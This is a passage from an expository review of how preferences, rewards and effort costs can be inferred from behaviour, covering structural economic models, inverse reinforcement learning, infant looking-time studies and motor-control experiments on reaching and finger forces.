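| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
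| Entry without a subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Entry with a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry with a 10% cut in entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

In the last column, leaving out a fixed cost of 5.5 per period creates an error of 5.5/0.05 = 110 over an infinite horizon, and the inferred scrap value rises by exactly that amount. In the middle column, the inferred entry cost is negative, so the percentage subsidy acts as a tax in the model.

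Rust's own application has this weakness too. He used his model to predict how often the company would replace engines at different replacement costs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that if the cost rises by a percentage, as it might when wages go up, the prediction depends on what he assumed. It would not depend on that assumption if the cost rose by a known dollar amount.

Predictions about some changes in the environment are safe if the researcher can measure part of the payoff separately. In the simulated market, the researcher knows the firm's operating profits at each level of demand from prices and quantities. All three models therefore make the same prediction when demand follows a different random pattern, even though predictions are usually risky when transition probabilities change. For predictions that do depend on the anchor, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues study how far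 the data can narrow the range of answers without determining a single one in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

Evidence from American farmland suggests that the usual anchors can be wrong. Each year, landowners choose whether to plant crops. A standard model sets the switching cost of not planting to zero, however long the field has been out of crops. Kalouptsidi and colleagues compared this model with one that doesn't need that assumption because it uses the resale price of land as a direct measure of v. The data rejected the assumption of zero costs. Under that assumption, the estimated cost of planting was $722 an acre straight after a crop and $2,584 after a year without one. With resale prices, the estimates were $1,229 and $1,119, which makes more sense if a year's rest improves the soil, although the margins of error were wide.

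Both models gave the same long-run response to higher crop returns, an elasticity of 0.57, as the theory predicts. Their predictions differed for a fertiliser tax, which the researchers represented as an increase in the cost of replanting equal to a tenth of what a year's rest saves. The model with the zeros found no saving on average, treated the tax as a subsidy and predicted 32 per cent more cropland, while the model with resale prices predicted 16 per cent less. The resale model also relies on an assumption, that the price of a field equals what it is worth to its owner, but researchers can at least check this against sales of farmland.

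## When the effort cost is unknown

Suppose that reaching a goal is worth 5 to one person and costs her 3 in effort, while for a second person it is worth 12 and costs 10. Each has a net gain of 2, so each would give up the goal for an effortless alternative only if it were worth more than 2. If bicycles halve the effort, the first person's net gain rises to 3.5 and the second's to 7. An offer of 5 to stay at home would then persuade the first person but not the second.

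An observer who watched the agents only before they had bicycles could learn the difference between value and effort but not the size of either, because one equation can't determine two unknowns. The observer could infer a benefit from a single push on a cart only because the effort cost was known.

### Preference or habit

An unknown baseline causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent goes left 80 per cent of the time, and her effort cost is λ times the divergence of her behaviour from her baseline. If she would go left with probability p when making no effort, then for a single choice

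r(left) − r(right) = λ [log(0.8/0.2) − log(p/(1 − p))].

If her baseline is 50 per cent left, she prefers left by 1.386λ. If it is 80 per cent left, she has no preference and is following a habit. If it is 90 per cent left, she prefers *right* by 0.811λ and is working against the habit. So without the baseline, the observer can't even tell which side she prefers.

Some experiments can't distinguish the three explanations. For example, if λ is 1 and we add a bonus of 1 for going right, all three predict that the agent will go left 60 per cent of the time. Doubling every reward does distinguish them, because they then predict that the agent will go left 94, 80 or 64 per cent of the time. The simplest test is to put the same prize at both ends. Any bias that remains is the baseline, provided that the habit itself hasn't changed.

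In the linearly solvable model, an observer who knows the baseline can infer the cost of each state from the policy. Kohjima, Matsubayashi and Sawada (2017), in *Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Solvable MDP*, study the case where she must infer the baseline too. They had in mind someone moving around a city, since nobody can observe how he would move if every place interested him equally. They prove that the answer is no longer unique. The observer can fit any policy perfectly by setting every state cost to zero and taking the observed behaviour as the baseline. This treats the agent as indifferent between states, an explanation that a known effort cost had ruled out.

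Their remedy is to study several groups that share a baseline but have different preferences. If morning drivers turn left at a junction 80 per cent of the time and evening drivers 50 per cent, the shared baseline cancels when we compare them, and in this model the morning drivers' preference for left must be stronger by 1.386. Any preference common to all the groups also cancels, so if a waterfront attracts drivers all day, we cannot use the data to separate its appeal from a baseline that already leads drivers there.

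Kohjima and colleagues use Gaussian priors to break this tie. They tested the method on drivers in a district of Yokohama, treating three periods of the day as three groups. The method predicted the drivers' moves on a later day better than one that assumed an even baseline. These predictions are useful for forecasting traffic, but they don't show that the method separated habit from preference correctly, because a zero cost with the right baseline would predict the same moves.

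### Any reward fits with the right planner

The habit explanation is a special case of a more general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain a person's behaviour with a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains everything about how the person pursues what she wants, including her biases and habits. The observer sees only the resulting policy.

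Without assumptions about the planner, every reward function fits the observed behavior. The woman who walks to the café might hate it there, if her planner sends her there whatever her reward function is. Watching her in more environments doesn't help, because her planner could ignore her reward function in those too. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the reward is undetermined even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. A second environment helped in earlier sections only because the observer already knew how the agent planned.

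Their poker example shows that opposite rewards can fit the same behavior even when the planner is sensible. Alice holds a full house, and Bob, who has been betting confidently, can beat her only with four tens. Alice calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that he probably has a weaker hand, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he has the four tens. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other in this hand, and Alice acts rationally on her beliefs in both cases. Someone who could read her mental procedure might be able to tell which explanation is true, but would first have to know what the procedure's parts represent.

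### Why simplicity may not help

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both, and they reason as follows:

1. A program that produces a fitting planner and reward needs only a little more code to produce the policy, by applying one to the other. So no fitting pair is much simpler than the policy itself.
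2. A few lines of code can turn the policy into a fitting pair that tells us nothing about what the person wants. One such pair has a reward of zero and a planner that always outputs the policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A third reverses the signs of the second, with a planner that seeks the lowest reward.
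3. These pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.
4. An explanation that people would find reasonable is probably more complex, because it also has to say which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are.

They support the last step with an experiment on anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers influence judgements. The last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of these people would have to specify how much of each price was bias. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as rational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting preferences from behaviour.

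This step is the weakest, and the paper presents it as a conjecture. A reasonable explanation may well be complex, but so is human behaviour. The shortest program for a person's policy might work by representing what she wants and then planning for it imperfectly. The uninformative pairs contain the policy, so in that case they would also contain the reasonable pair and be slightly longer than it. The argument also seems to prove too much, since someone could equally say that the simplest physics has no initial conditions and a single law listing everything that happens, yet few physicists would give up on simplicity for that reason. However, physicists can test rival laws in new experiments, whereas all the fitting pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation.

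This objection does not affect a separate part of the argument. For any planner and reward that fit the behaviour, we can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner treat every reward as its negative, and the behaviour stays the same. For example, a programmer could write a program that stores how much the woman likes each place and picks the highest number, or one that stores how much she dislikes each place and picks the lowest. The two programs are about equally long, so their length doesn't show which set of numbers is the reward.

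Requiring the planner and reward to be similarly complex doesn't obviously help either. It excludes the three uninformative pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could use one of them in half the states and another in the rest.

### Borrowing human assumptions

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as acting reasonably. Some are very weak, such as the assumption that people get what they want more often than they get its opposite, which is enough to exclude the reversed reward.

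*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility for teaching an algorithm to distinguish preferences, beliefs and biases. In the optimistic case, a few labelled examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", are enough to teach it roughly what each of these is. It can then interpret psychology papers and novels and learn much more from them. In the pessimistic case, the three are too entangled for a few examples to separate. The algorithm could then predict perfectly what a psychologist will write but still not learn from it what anyone prefers.

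Suppose a woman says that she would have gone to the café but couldn't face the walk. We could count her reluctance as a cost she was right to weigh, or as a bias that kept her from something she wanted. Labelling anchoring as a bias doesn't settle which it is, so such examples may not be enough to classify reluctance like hers.

Another response is to learn the planner from tasks where the reward is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) states that behaviour alone cannot identify a reward, and describes earlier work that takes this approach. In one study, researchers used the knowledge that hitting obstacles is undesirable to estimate how skilled people were at a driving task. An observer can then use the estimated planner to infer rewards in other tasks, if people plan the same way in them.

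Once the observer knows the planner, a person's bias can be useful. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone standing near a hole, with prizes of different sizes in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever prize she prefers, but an over-optimistic person risks falling in and heads for the larger prize, which reveals her preference.

### Measuring effort separately

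Effort is a part of the planner that researchers can change in an experiment. Three kinds of experiment are possible for the two people who each have a net gain of 2.

The first is to charge them for reaching the goal. Both give up when the charge exceeds 2, so this measures only the net gain.

The second experiment keeps the reward the same and varies the effort. As the effort increases, the first person gives up at 5/3 (about 1.67) times the original amount, and the second person at 12/10 (1.2) times. This multiple is the ratio of the reward's value, R, to the original effort cost, C. Together with the net gain of 2, it determines both numbers. For the first person, R = (5/3)C and R − C = 2, so C is 3 and R is 5.

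The third approach keeps the movement the same and varies the reward. The experimenter removes the goal and pays people to make the movement, so the payment is their only reason to do it. The smallest payment they accept is the effort cost, 3 for one and 10 for the other.

Each method needs an assumption. The third assumes that a walk is as tiring when done for pay as when done for coffee. The second assumes that we know how effort grows with distance. Suppose the first person stops when the distance is 1.67 times as long. If effort rises in proportion to distance, the observations imply a cost of 3 and a value of 5. If effort rises with the square of distance, her effort cost has risen 2.78 times, and the same observations imply a cost of 1.125 and a value of 3.125.

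Körding, Fukunaga and colleagues (2004), in *A Neuroeconomics Approach to Inferring Utility Functions in Sensorimotor Control*, measured how effort grows without assuming a formula for it. Five people held the handle of a robot, which pushed on the hand with two pulses of force, one after the other, that differed in strength and duration. Each person then chose which pulse to feel again, and was told to pick the one that took less effort. There was no goal to reach, so differences in reward could not explain the choices.

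The researchers found pairs of pulses that felt equally effortful by adjusting one pulse until people chose it half the time. Three simple formulas failed to fit these pairs, namely force times duration, squared force times duration, and maximum force alone. For pulses shorter than about 150 milliseconds, a longer pulse had to be weaker to feel equally effortful. But above about 500 milliseconds, people put up with more force if the pulse was longer, and they preferred a two-second pulse to a one-second pulse. The researchers attribute this to the slower build-up of long pulses, which gave people time to brace against them.

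These comparisons show which pulses cost the same, but not how much more one costs than another. To measure this, Körding and colleagues offered a weaker, shorter pulse twice in a row and assumed that feeling it twice cost twice as much as feeling it once. When force and duration grew together, the cost rose roughly as (force × duration)^1.1, with a standard error of 0.15 in the exponent. Doubling both therefore made a pulse about 4.6 times as costly. A cost proportional to squared force times duration would have given an exponent of 1.5 and made the pulse 8 times as costly. This is evidence against the usual squared cost, but it comes from only five people resisting brief pushes.

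Choices between gambles can also be used to measure the cost of effort, but people may dislike the risk as well as the effort. Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2011), in *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off*, had people choose between a fixed effort and one that might turn out lower or higher. They varied the average of the risky effort while keeping its variance the same, to find the average at which people chose each option equally often. Any difference between that average and the fixed effort measures the person's attitude to risk. An observer who ignored this attitude would misjudge the cost of effort.

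The cost people use when choosing between movements may also differ from the cost that shapes a movement once it begins. *What makes a reach movement effortful* compares the two and argues that decisions and motor control follow common principles of minimisation.

### Does effort stay the same when the task changes?

Measuring effort in one task is useful only if the same cost applies in others. Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs*, tested this by keeping the reward the same and changing the physics. Eight people pushed or pulled on a fixed handle to steer an 80-kilogram virtual mass up or down as it crossed a screen in 1.7 seconds. Hitting the target earned 100 points, and the score fell with the square of the error.

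In the first setting, nothing interfered with the mass. In the second, the middle of the screen marked the edge of a cliff, and an extra force of 65 newtons pulled the mass down if it dropped below that edge. Two more settings combined the cliff with small or large random disturbances. People did 300 scored trials in each setting, and the researchers analysed the successful trials from the last 200.

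The researchers fitted each person's cost in the first setting only. They took the penalty for missing the target from the scoring rule, so the fit expressed effort in points. Seven other weights, including those on force and its rate of change, were free. The researchers then predicted how the same person would behave near the cliff.

The predictions had the right general shape. As the danger grew, both the people and the models steered further from the edge, and the predicted and actual positions correlated at 0.94, 0.88 and 0.95 on average in the three cliff settings. But the details were wrong. With large disturbances, for example, people's maximum distance from the edge averaged 10.0 cm, compared with a predicted 11.7 cm. In each setting, the researchers compared four such measures for each of the eight people. Of these 32 comparisons, 25 showed a significant difference with the cliff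 alone, 29 with small disturbances and 27 with large ones.

The formula failed 19 of the 32 comparisons even in the first setting, where the researchers had fitted the effort cost, so its later failures don't show that people's effort costs changed. Berniker and colleagues conclude that they can neither show that people kept the same effort cost nor rule it out. The tests also had enough trials to detect quite small errors, so the number of failures is a poor guide to how large the errors were. The researchers suggest that a better formula might include higher powers, or terms that combine two variables. They also raise the possibility that people have no fixed cost function.

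Changing one part of the situation at a time can also separate other motives. Someone who carries a neighbour's shopping may enjoy the exercise or care about the neighbour. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that an observer must see people in several groups to determine what each wants for themselves, even if she already knows how altruistic they are. Under the same conditions, not knowing their altruism adds no further ambiguity. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) addresses a similar problem with opponents, since a player who always faces the same strategy reveals her preferences only for that contest. The paper's method therefore chooses further experiments to resolve the ambiguities that matter for playing against her.

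### What infants infer from a barrier

People seem to use effort to judge value from a very early age. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed 24 infants animated films in which a character could jump over a barrier to reach one of two other characters, a square or a triangle. It jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one to reach the square, and jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one to reach the triangle. It reached each equally often.

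The infants then saw the character standing on level ground between the square and the triangle. They looked for 28.4 seconds on average when it went to the square, and 21.8 seconds when it went to the triangle. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so this suggests that they expected the character to prefer the triangle, for which it had made more effort.

A higher jump is also longer and faster, so the researchers replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness for another 24 infants, and with gaps of different widths for a further 32. The difference appeared again both times, at 30.9 seconds against 27.1 and 23.1 against 17.5. It was only just statistically significant in each experiment, but it was in the same direction in all three, and the researchers had predicted that direction in the last two. They conclude that infants have an abstract idea of cost, but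 leave open whether that cost is felt effort or physical force, and whether infants also weigh risk. In the third experiment, the wider gap may simply have looked more dangerous, since the infants had first watched a ball fall into each gap and shatter.

The inference needs surprisingly little. Suppose that staying put is worth zero, and that the low, medium and high barriers cost c₁, c₂ and c₃. The character's choices then imply

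c₁ ≤ R(square) ≤ c₂ ≤ R(triangle) ≤ c₃.

An observer who knows only that higher barriers cost more can conclude that the triangle is worth at least as much as the square. If she also assumes that the costs are 1, 2 and 3, she can estimate that the square is worth between 1 and 2 and the triangle between 2 and 3. With barriers of intermediate height she could halve a range with each further choice, so five choices would narrow a range of 1 to about 0.03. But if the costs are really 1, 4 and 9, the square is worth between 1 and 4 and the triangle between 4 and 9, so a mistake about how effort grows with height can make her estimates wrong without changing the order.

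Liu and colleagues model the infants as inferring reward and cost together, starting from a prior over both and assuming that the character maximises reward minus cost. These are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The films are equally consistent with a character that dislikes the triangle and plans perversely, but the infants apparently did not expect that. The experiments don't show whether infants are born with these assumptions or develop them by watching others and moving their own bodies.

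The laboratory measurements rely on the same assumptions. An experimenter who pays someone to walk assumes that the walker wants the money and plans sensibly to get it. If her planner could be anything, we couldn't infer her effort cost from her accepting the offer, just as we couldn't infer from her walk how much she wanted coffee. Measuring effort separately replaces a broad assumption about how people plan with narrower ones that are easier to believe, but it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

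### Comparing effort between people

These methods express value in units of effort, which works well for comparisons within one person. If the most effort a character would spend on a jump is twice as great for the triangle as for the square, then the triangle is worth twice as much to that character, whatever the unit. Comparisons between people are less certain because the unit may not be the same for each person.

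Suppose two people can win the same concert ticket by pushing on a handle for a minute, and both refuse once the required force exceeds 20 newtons. One can push with at most 40 newtons and the other with 100. They value the ticket equally if effort is measured in newtons, but if it is measured as a share of each person's maximum force, the first values the ticket at 50 per cent and the second at 20 per cent. The two units predict each person's choices equally well.

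More choices of this kind wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because multiplying all of one person's rewards and effort costs by 10 leaves her decisions unchanged. It didn't matter that the observer couldn't tell dollars from cents when predicting one agent, but it matters when someone adds up the rewards of two. Paying people doesn't solve the problem, because the same sum may mean more to a poor person than to a rich one. Noisy choices don't solve it either, because they reveal values only relative to each person's own noise.

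Körding and colleagues also had to choose a unit, and arbitrarily set the cost of one reference pulse to 1. They found that the *shape* of the cost was similar across their five participants. If this holds more widely, an observer could measure in detail how the cost of effort grows for a few people and use the result for others, leaving one unknown scale factor per person. She could then compare how steeply two people's costs rise, but not how much either of them minds a given push.

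A robot that can fetch only one coffee for two tired people needs that scale factor, or some substitute for it. It might assign the same effort cost to a given share of each person's strength, or to a given amount of energy. By choosing a unit, the robot's designers partly decide whose tiredness counts for more. In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin writes that combining different people's preferences inevitably seems to require strong normative assumptions, though a good voting procedure might reduce their number.

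## What is found when the costs behind human movement are inferred

Körding and colleagues measured the cost of effort by asking people to compare pushes, but most researchers record ordinary movements and look for a cost that would make them optimal. Many different costs might do so, just as many café payoffs fitted the same walk.

The usual method starts with a list of candidate costs, such as jerk, torque change and energy, and assumes that people minimise a weighted sum of them:

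C = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ.

A program tries some weights, calculates the best movement for them, and measures how far that movement is from the recorded one. It adjusts the weights and repeats the process until the two movements get no closer. Engineers call the method bilevel because a search for the best movement runs inside a search for the best weights. Researchers usually fix one weight at 1 to set the scale.

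A method that infers the costs behind human movement can succeed in three ways. The inferred cost may reproduce the movements used to fit it. It may predict new movements, by other people or in other conditions. Or it may be the true cost, which researchers can check only in simulations where they chose the cost themselves. A cost can reproduce the fitted movements without predicting new ones, and it can predict new ones without being the true cost.

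### Reaching for a bar

In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, Berret and colleagues asked 20 people to sit facing a tall vertical bar, close their eyes and quickly touch any point on it with a fingertip. Each person did this 20 times from each of five starting postures, for a total of 2,000 reaches.

If the target is a point, every theory predicts the same endpoint, and the predicted paths are often nearly the same. If the target is a bar, each cost also determines where the hand lands. Suppose someone's upper arm and forearm are each 35 cm long, with the upper arm hanging straight down and the forearm pointing forward. The bar is 59.5 cm in front of the shoulder, which is 85 per cent of the arm's length, as in the experiment. For a reach of fixed duration, the jerk cost rises with the square of the distance the hand travels, so minimising jerk takes the hand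 straight ahead to the nearest point on the bar, 35 cm below the shoulder. Minimising squared angular acceleration at the shoulder and elbow instead keeps the changes in joint angle small, and the hand lands only about 14 cm below the shoulder.

People could have touched the bar anywhere, but most kept returning to the same region from a given posture. Only two of the 20 behaved erratically.

Berret and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of eight costs to each person's average movements. The best fits mainly combined mechanical energy, measured as the absolute work done by the joint torques, with smoothness of the joint movements. For the most typical person, energy made up 58 per cent of the total cost and angular acceleration 28 per cent. Across all participants, energy averaged about 40 per cent and joint smoothness about 35 per cent.

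Squared motor commands, the usual measure of effort, contributed almost nothing. A model that minimised only this cost was off by up to 23 cm in predicting where people touched the bar, compared with about 5 cm for a model based on joint smoothness alone. In the two-finger task, however, plain squared force had the largest weight, so the two experiments don't support a single cost for all tasks. The large share for energy is also hard to reconcile with the finding that people ignored a lower-energy path when a robot pushed on their hand, unless years of practice have made only their ordinary reaches energy-efficient.

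The percentages need care because a cost can make up much of the total without influencing the movement. Suppose two fingers must press with a combined force of 10 newtons, and the cost is f₁² + f₂² + 10(f₁ + f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the fingers' forces. At the best split, 5 and 5, the squares contribute 50 and the plain sum contributes 100, or two-thirds of the total. But the plain sum contributes 100 at every split, so it has no effect on the choice. Better evidence that energy influences movement is that no combination of costs without it could reproduce the upward bulge in people's paths from two of the starting postures.

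The fitted costs reproduced the recorded movements with average errors of 1.7 to 6.5 cm, depending on the person. The researchers then used one combined cost for everyone, weighting energy ten times as heavily as angular acceleration. This matched the paths better than any individual cost did alone, but it missed the landing point by about 8 cm, more than smoothness alone did. Using one ratio for everyone limits overfitting, but the ratio came from the same reaches, so the fit doesn't show that the cost can predict new movements.

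A mixture might also fit better simply because two costs that err in opposite directions can often be combined to match something in between. From the two postures where people's paths bulged slightly upwards, energy alone predicted too large a bulge and angular acceleration alone predicted a downward one. Berret and colleagues note that one of their single costs, which selects a kind of shortest path through the possible joint angles, did fairly well with no weights to adjust. They leave open whether the mixture's extra accuracy justifies its complexity, and they accept that a theory in which the brain freely combines costs to suit each task could explain almost anything.

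### When only one additive cost fits

Berret and colleagues could not prove that only their weights fitted, so they repeated the search from different starting weights and checked that the results were similar. Uniqueness can be proved for simpler tasks. Terekhov and Zatsiorsky (2011), in *Analytical and numerical analysis of inverse optimization problems*, study when behaviour determines a unique cost. Their theory covers additive costs, in which each finger's cost depends only on that finger's force, and tasks with linear requirements, such as a fixed total force.

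We can't identify the cost people minimise just by observing how two fingers share a total force, even if we see the split at every possible total. Suppose the index finger always produces 80 per cent of the force and the little finger 20 per cent. At the best split, a little more force from either finger must add the same amount to the cost. If f₁ and f₂ are the forces from the index and little fingers, both f₁²/0.8 + f₂²/0.2 and f₁⁴/0.8³ + f₂⁴/0.2³ meet this condition. A suitable cost exists for every power above 1, so we can't tell from the split whether people minimise squares or fourth powers.

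A second requirement can remove this ambiguity. Suppose three fingers press on a plate, one directly over a pivot and the others 1 cm to either side. They must produce a given total force and a given turning force, f₃ − f₁. Replacing a little force from the middle finger with half as much from each outer finger changes neither quantity. At the optimum, this swap can't save anything, so if hᵢ is the slope of finger i's cost,

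h₁(f₁) + h₃(f₃) = 2h₂(f₂).

Suppose the experimenter varies both requirements independently and finds that the middle finger's force is always the average of the outer two. Minimising the sum of squared forces fits this behaviour, but minimising the sum of fourth powers doesn't, because it would require the cubes of the outer two forces to add up to twice the cube of the middle one. With forces of 1, 2 and 3 newtons, 1³ + 3³ is 28, while 2 × 2³ is 16.

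Only quadratic costs fit. If we move a force d from finger 3 to finger 1, the average of the two forces stays the same, and so does the right-hand side of the equation. The slope h₁ must therefore rise by as much as h₃ falls, whatever forces the two fingers started from. Each slope then always changes by the same amount for the same step in force, so it is a straight line and the cost is quadratic. The observer still doesn't know the cost's overall scale, and could add any multiple of the total force or the turning force to it, but neither affects how people share the force in this task.

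The argument needs at least two requirements that the experimenter can vary independently, and a task that does not split into separate parts. If each hand had its own targets, for example, the observer could not compare the scales of the two hands' costs. A single task, with one total and one turning force, is not enough because it reveals only one relation between three slopes, each at a single force, and countless costs satisfy that relation.

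Latash (2012), in *Movements that are Both Variable and Optimal*, describes a method that computes the cost from behaviour over a range of task values instead of starting from a list of guesses. When people pressed with four fingers to produce a given total force and turning force, the computed costs outperformed several traditional ones. The method also tests whether people are optimising at all. In the three-finger example, the recorded forces must lie on a plane if the cost is quadratic. The angle between that plane and the one that best fits the data shows how consistently someone follows the cost. By this measure, people with Parkinson's disease are less consistent, and healthy older people are too, to a lesser degree.

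The cost inferred for fingers holding an object had quadratic and linear terms, and it predicted how people shared force over a wide range of loads. The linear terms let a fixed cost produce different shares at different forces. For example, the cost ½f₁² + 4f₁ + f₂² splits a total force of 8 newtons evenly between two fingers, but splits 28 newtons 62–38. Kolossiatis and colleagues found that the stronger finger took on more of the load at high forces and concluded that people change their cost function, but the change in shares alone is not enough to show this.

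### Weights that change during the reach

Two recent studies reanalyzed Berret and colleagues' recordings, letting the weights vary during each reach. Both use a method in which a movement's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises. The method calculates the best movement for the current weights, then adjusts the weights to make the recorded movements more probable relative to that one. This is much faster than a full bilevel search, so it can handle many more weights.

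In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025) divided each reach into one, six or eight sections and gave each section its own weights on seven costs. They fitted the weights to ten of one person's reaches from each posture, then tested them on that person's other ten and on 20 by someone else. The table shows the average errors in joint angle.

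| Sections | Reaches used for fitting | Same person's other reaches | Another person's reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4° | 10.9° | 11.5° |
| 6 | 6.4° | 7.7° | 7.9° |
| 8 | 5.6° | 7.0° | 8.2° |

The last two columns are real predictions, and varying the weights clearly improved them. Going from six sections to eight made little difference, and the error for the other person rose slightly. With eight sections there are 56 weights for each posture, so some overfitting would not be surprising. The test involved only one new person and the same five postures, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of reach.

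In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) extended this to 15 people and let the weights change almost continuously. With separate weights for each person and posture, the average error was 9.6°, compared with 15.4° for Berret and colleagues' fixed weights. For a single set of changing weights fitted to everyone, they report an average error of 11.2°, 28 per cent lower than with the fixed weights, but their figures for the five postures average 12.5°, which is about 20 per cent lower. All 15 people contributed reaches to the fit, so this doesn't test whether the weights work for someone new.

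Some of the improvement may also come from the fitting method rather than the changing weights. Berret and colleagues fitted the path of the fingertip, whereas the new studies both fit joint angles and use them to compare the results. The 2025 comparison between one section and eight is fairer because it uses the same method for both.

Both studies found that joint acceleration was the most important cost, with its weight highest at the start and end of the reach. Energy made up about 40 per cent of the total cost in the original analysis but mattered little in the later one. Mehrdad and colleagues suggest that the recordings may never have been sufficient to identify a role for energy, because many combinations of costs fit about equally badly when errors are so large.

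The new weights may be ambiguous too. Suppose one joint moves from rest to rest without gravity, and the cost is the total over time of w(t)a(t)², where a is acceleration and w is a time-varying weight. For the best movement, w(t)a(t) follows a straight line from positive to negative. Any recorded movement that speeds up once and then slows down once is therefore exactly optimal for some positive weight. One such weight is a falling straight line that crosses zero when the acceleration does, divided by the acceleration.

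For a minimum-jerk reach, this weight is proportional to

1/[s(1 − s)],

where s is the fraction of the time that has passed. It is 2.8 times as high a tenth of the way through as at the midpoint, and it rises without limit towards both ends. This resembles the pattern in the two studies. Someone who minimised jerk throughout the reach would therefore seem to care more about acceleration at the start and end, even though her priorities never changed.

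The candidate costs in both studies included torque change, which is equivalent to jerk in this one-joint example. A constant weight on torque change and a changing weight on acceleration can therefore explain the same movement, but only the changing weight implies that people's priorities shift. With two joints and gravity, the two explanations no longer match exactly, so the real recordings may contain some evidence about which is right. But accurate predictions for another person can't show which is right if that person's speed follows the same bell-shaped curve. Pushing the arm in the middle of the reach might, because minimising acceleration allows a sudden correction, while minimising jerk requires a gradual one.

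### Recovering a known cost in simulation

Simulations can test directly whether a method finds the true weights. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, chose weights for five costs and calculated the best reach under those weights for a simulated two-joint arm. They added noise of 0.1° to 10° to the joint angles and tried to recover the weights from this one movement.

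At most noise levels the recovered weights were close to the true ones, but at some the method got the weights wrong even though it reproduced the movement well. The researchers attribute these errors to costs that tend to rise and fall together, such as joint velocity and joint jerk. Shifting weight from one to the other barely changes the best movement, so even a little noise can make the wrong weights fit slightly better. They expect that fitting several movements at once would help.

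Bečanović and colleagues' method also took about half a second, compared with eight seconds for the ordinary bilevel search. An older method, which chooses the cost whose optimality conditions the data violate least, is fast too, but they cite evidence that noise of only 0.1° can cause it to make large errors in both the weights and the movement.

These simulations are a favourable test because the true cost was a mixture of the candidates, whereas a real person might minimise something that isn't on the researcher's list. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, propose measuring the distance from the recorded movement to the nearest movement that any weighting of the candidates could produce. If that distance is large, the list is wrong, and adjusting the weights won't help.

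Suppose a single number describes a movement, and three equally curved quadratic costs have their minima at 0, 1 and 2. Any weighted sum of these costs is then lowest at the weighted average of 0, 1 and 2. If the recorded movement is 3, the nearest movement the costs can explain is 2, so the list is missing a cost. If the recorded movement is 1, the costs can explain it, but we can't tell whether the person minimises only the middle cost or an equal mixture of the outer two. Similarly, people in the bar experiment who seem to minimise a mixture of energy and smoothness might instead be minimising a single cost that lies between them.

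The search for the nearest movement may stop at a weighting that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so Bečanović and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the distance. In a small artificial example with 100 noisy data points, the true distance averaged 4.09 and the lower bound 3.78, while the older shortcut chose weights whose movements were 6.98 away. A researcher who needed errors below 3 could have rejected the list of costs using the lower bound alone.

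### Separating costs from sensory uncertainty

The bar-reaching studies fit average movements or look for one best movement, and they mostly treat the differences between repetitions as noise. But those differences can help separate what a person wants from what she can see.

Suppose a dot jumps sideways by a distance drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 2 cm, and a person has to follow it with her finger. On average she moves half as far as the dot. She may see the dot perfectly but find moving effortful. If she minimises (x − u)² + αu², where x is the jump and u is her movement, she moves x/(1 + α), so α must be 1. Alternatively, moving may take her no effort but her view of the dot is blurred, with an error whose standard deviation is also 2 cm. Because large jumps are rarer than small ones, her best estimate of the jump is then half of what she sees.

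The two explanations predict the same average movement but different amounts of scatter. If the dot repeatedly makes the same jump, the person with perfect sight moves the same distance each time, while the other person's movements vary with a standard deviation of 1 cm, half the error in what she sees. If a person's movements instead have a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the error in what she sees must be 1 cm. Her best estimate is then 80 per cent of what she sees, and α must be 0.6 to bring the average movement down to half the jump. Unsteady muscles would also add scatter, but it would grow with the size of the movement, whereas scatter from blurred sight does not.

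In 2021 Matthias Schultheis, Dominik Straub and Constantin Rothkopf developed a method that applies this kind of reasoning to whole movements. The experimenter can't observe what the person perceived, so the method accounts for everything she might have perceived when calculating how probable the recorded movements are under each candidate cost. They tested it on simulated movements, where they knew the true cost.

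In the dot example, the inferred effort cost also depends on what the person believes about the jumps. The calculation assumed she knew that their standard deviation was 2 cm. If she thought it was 1 cm, her best estimate of each jump would be only half of what she saw, and the same movements, with the same scatter of 0.5 cm, would imply an effort cost of zero.
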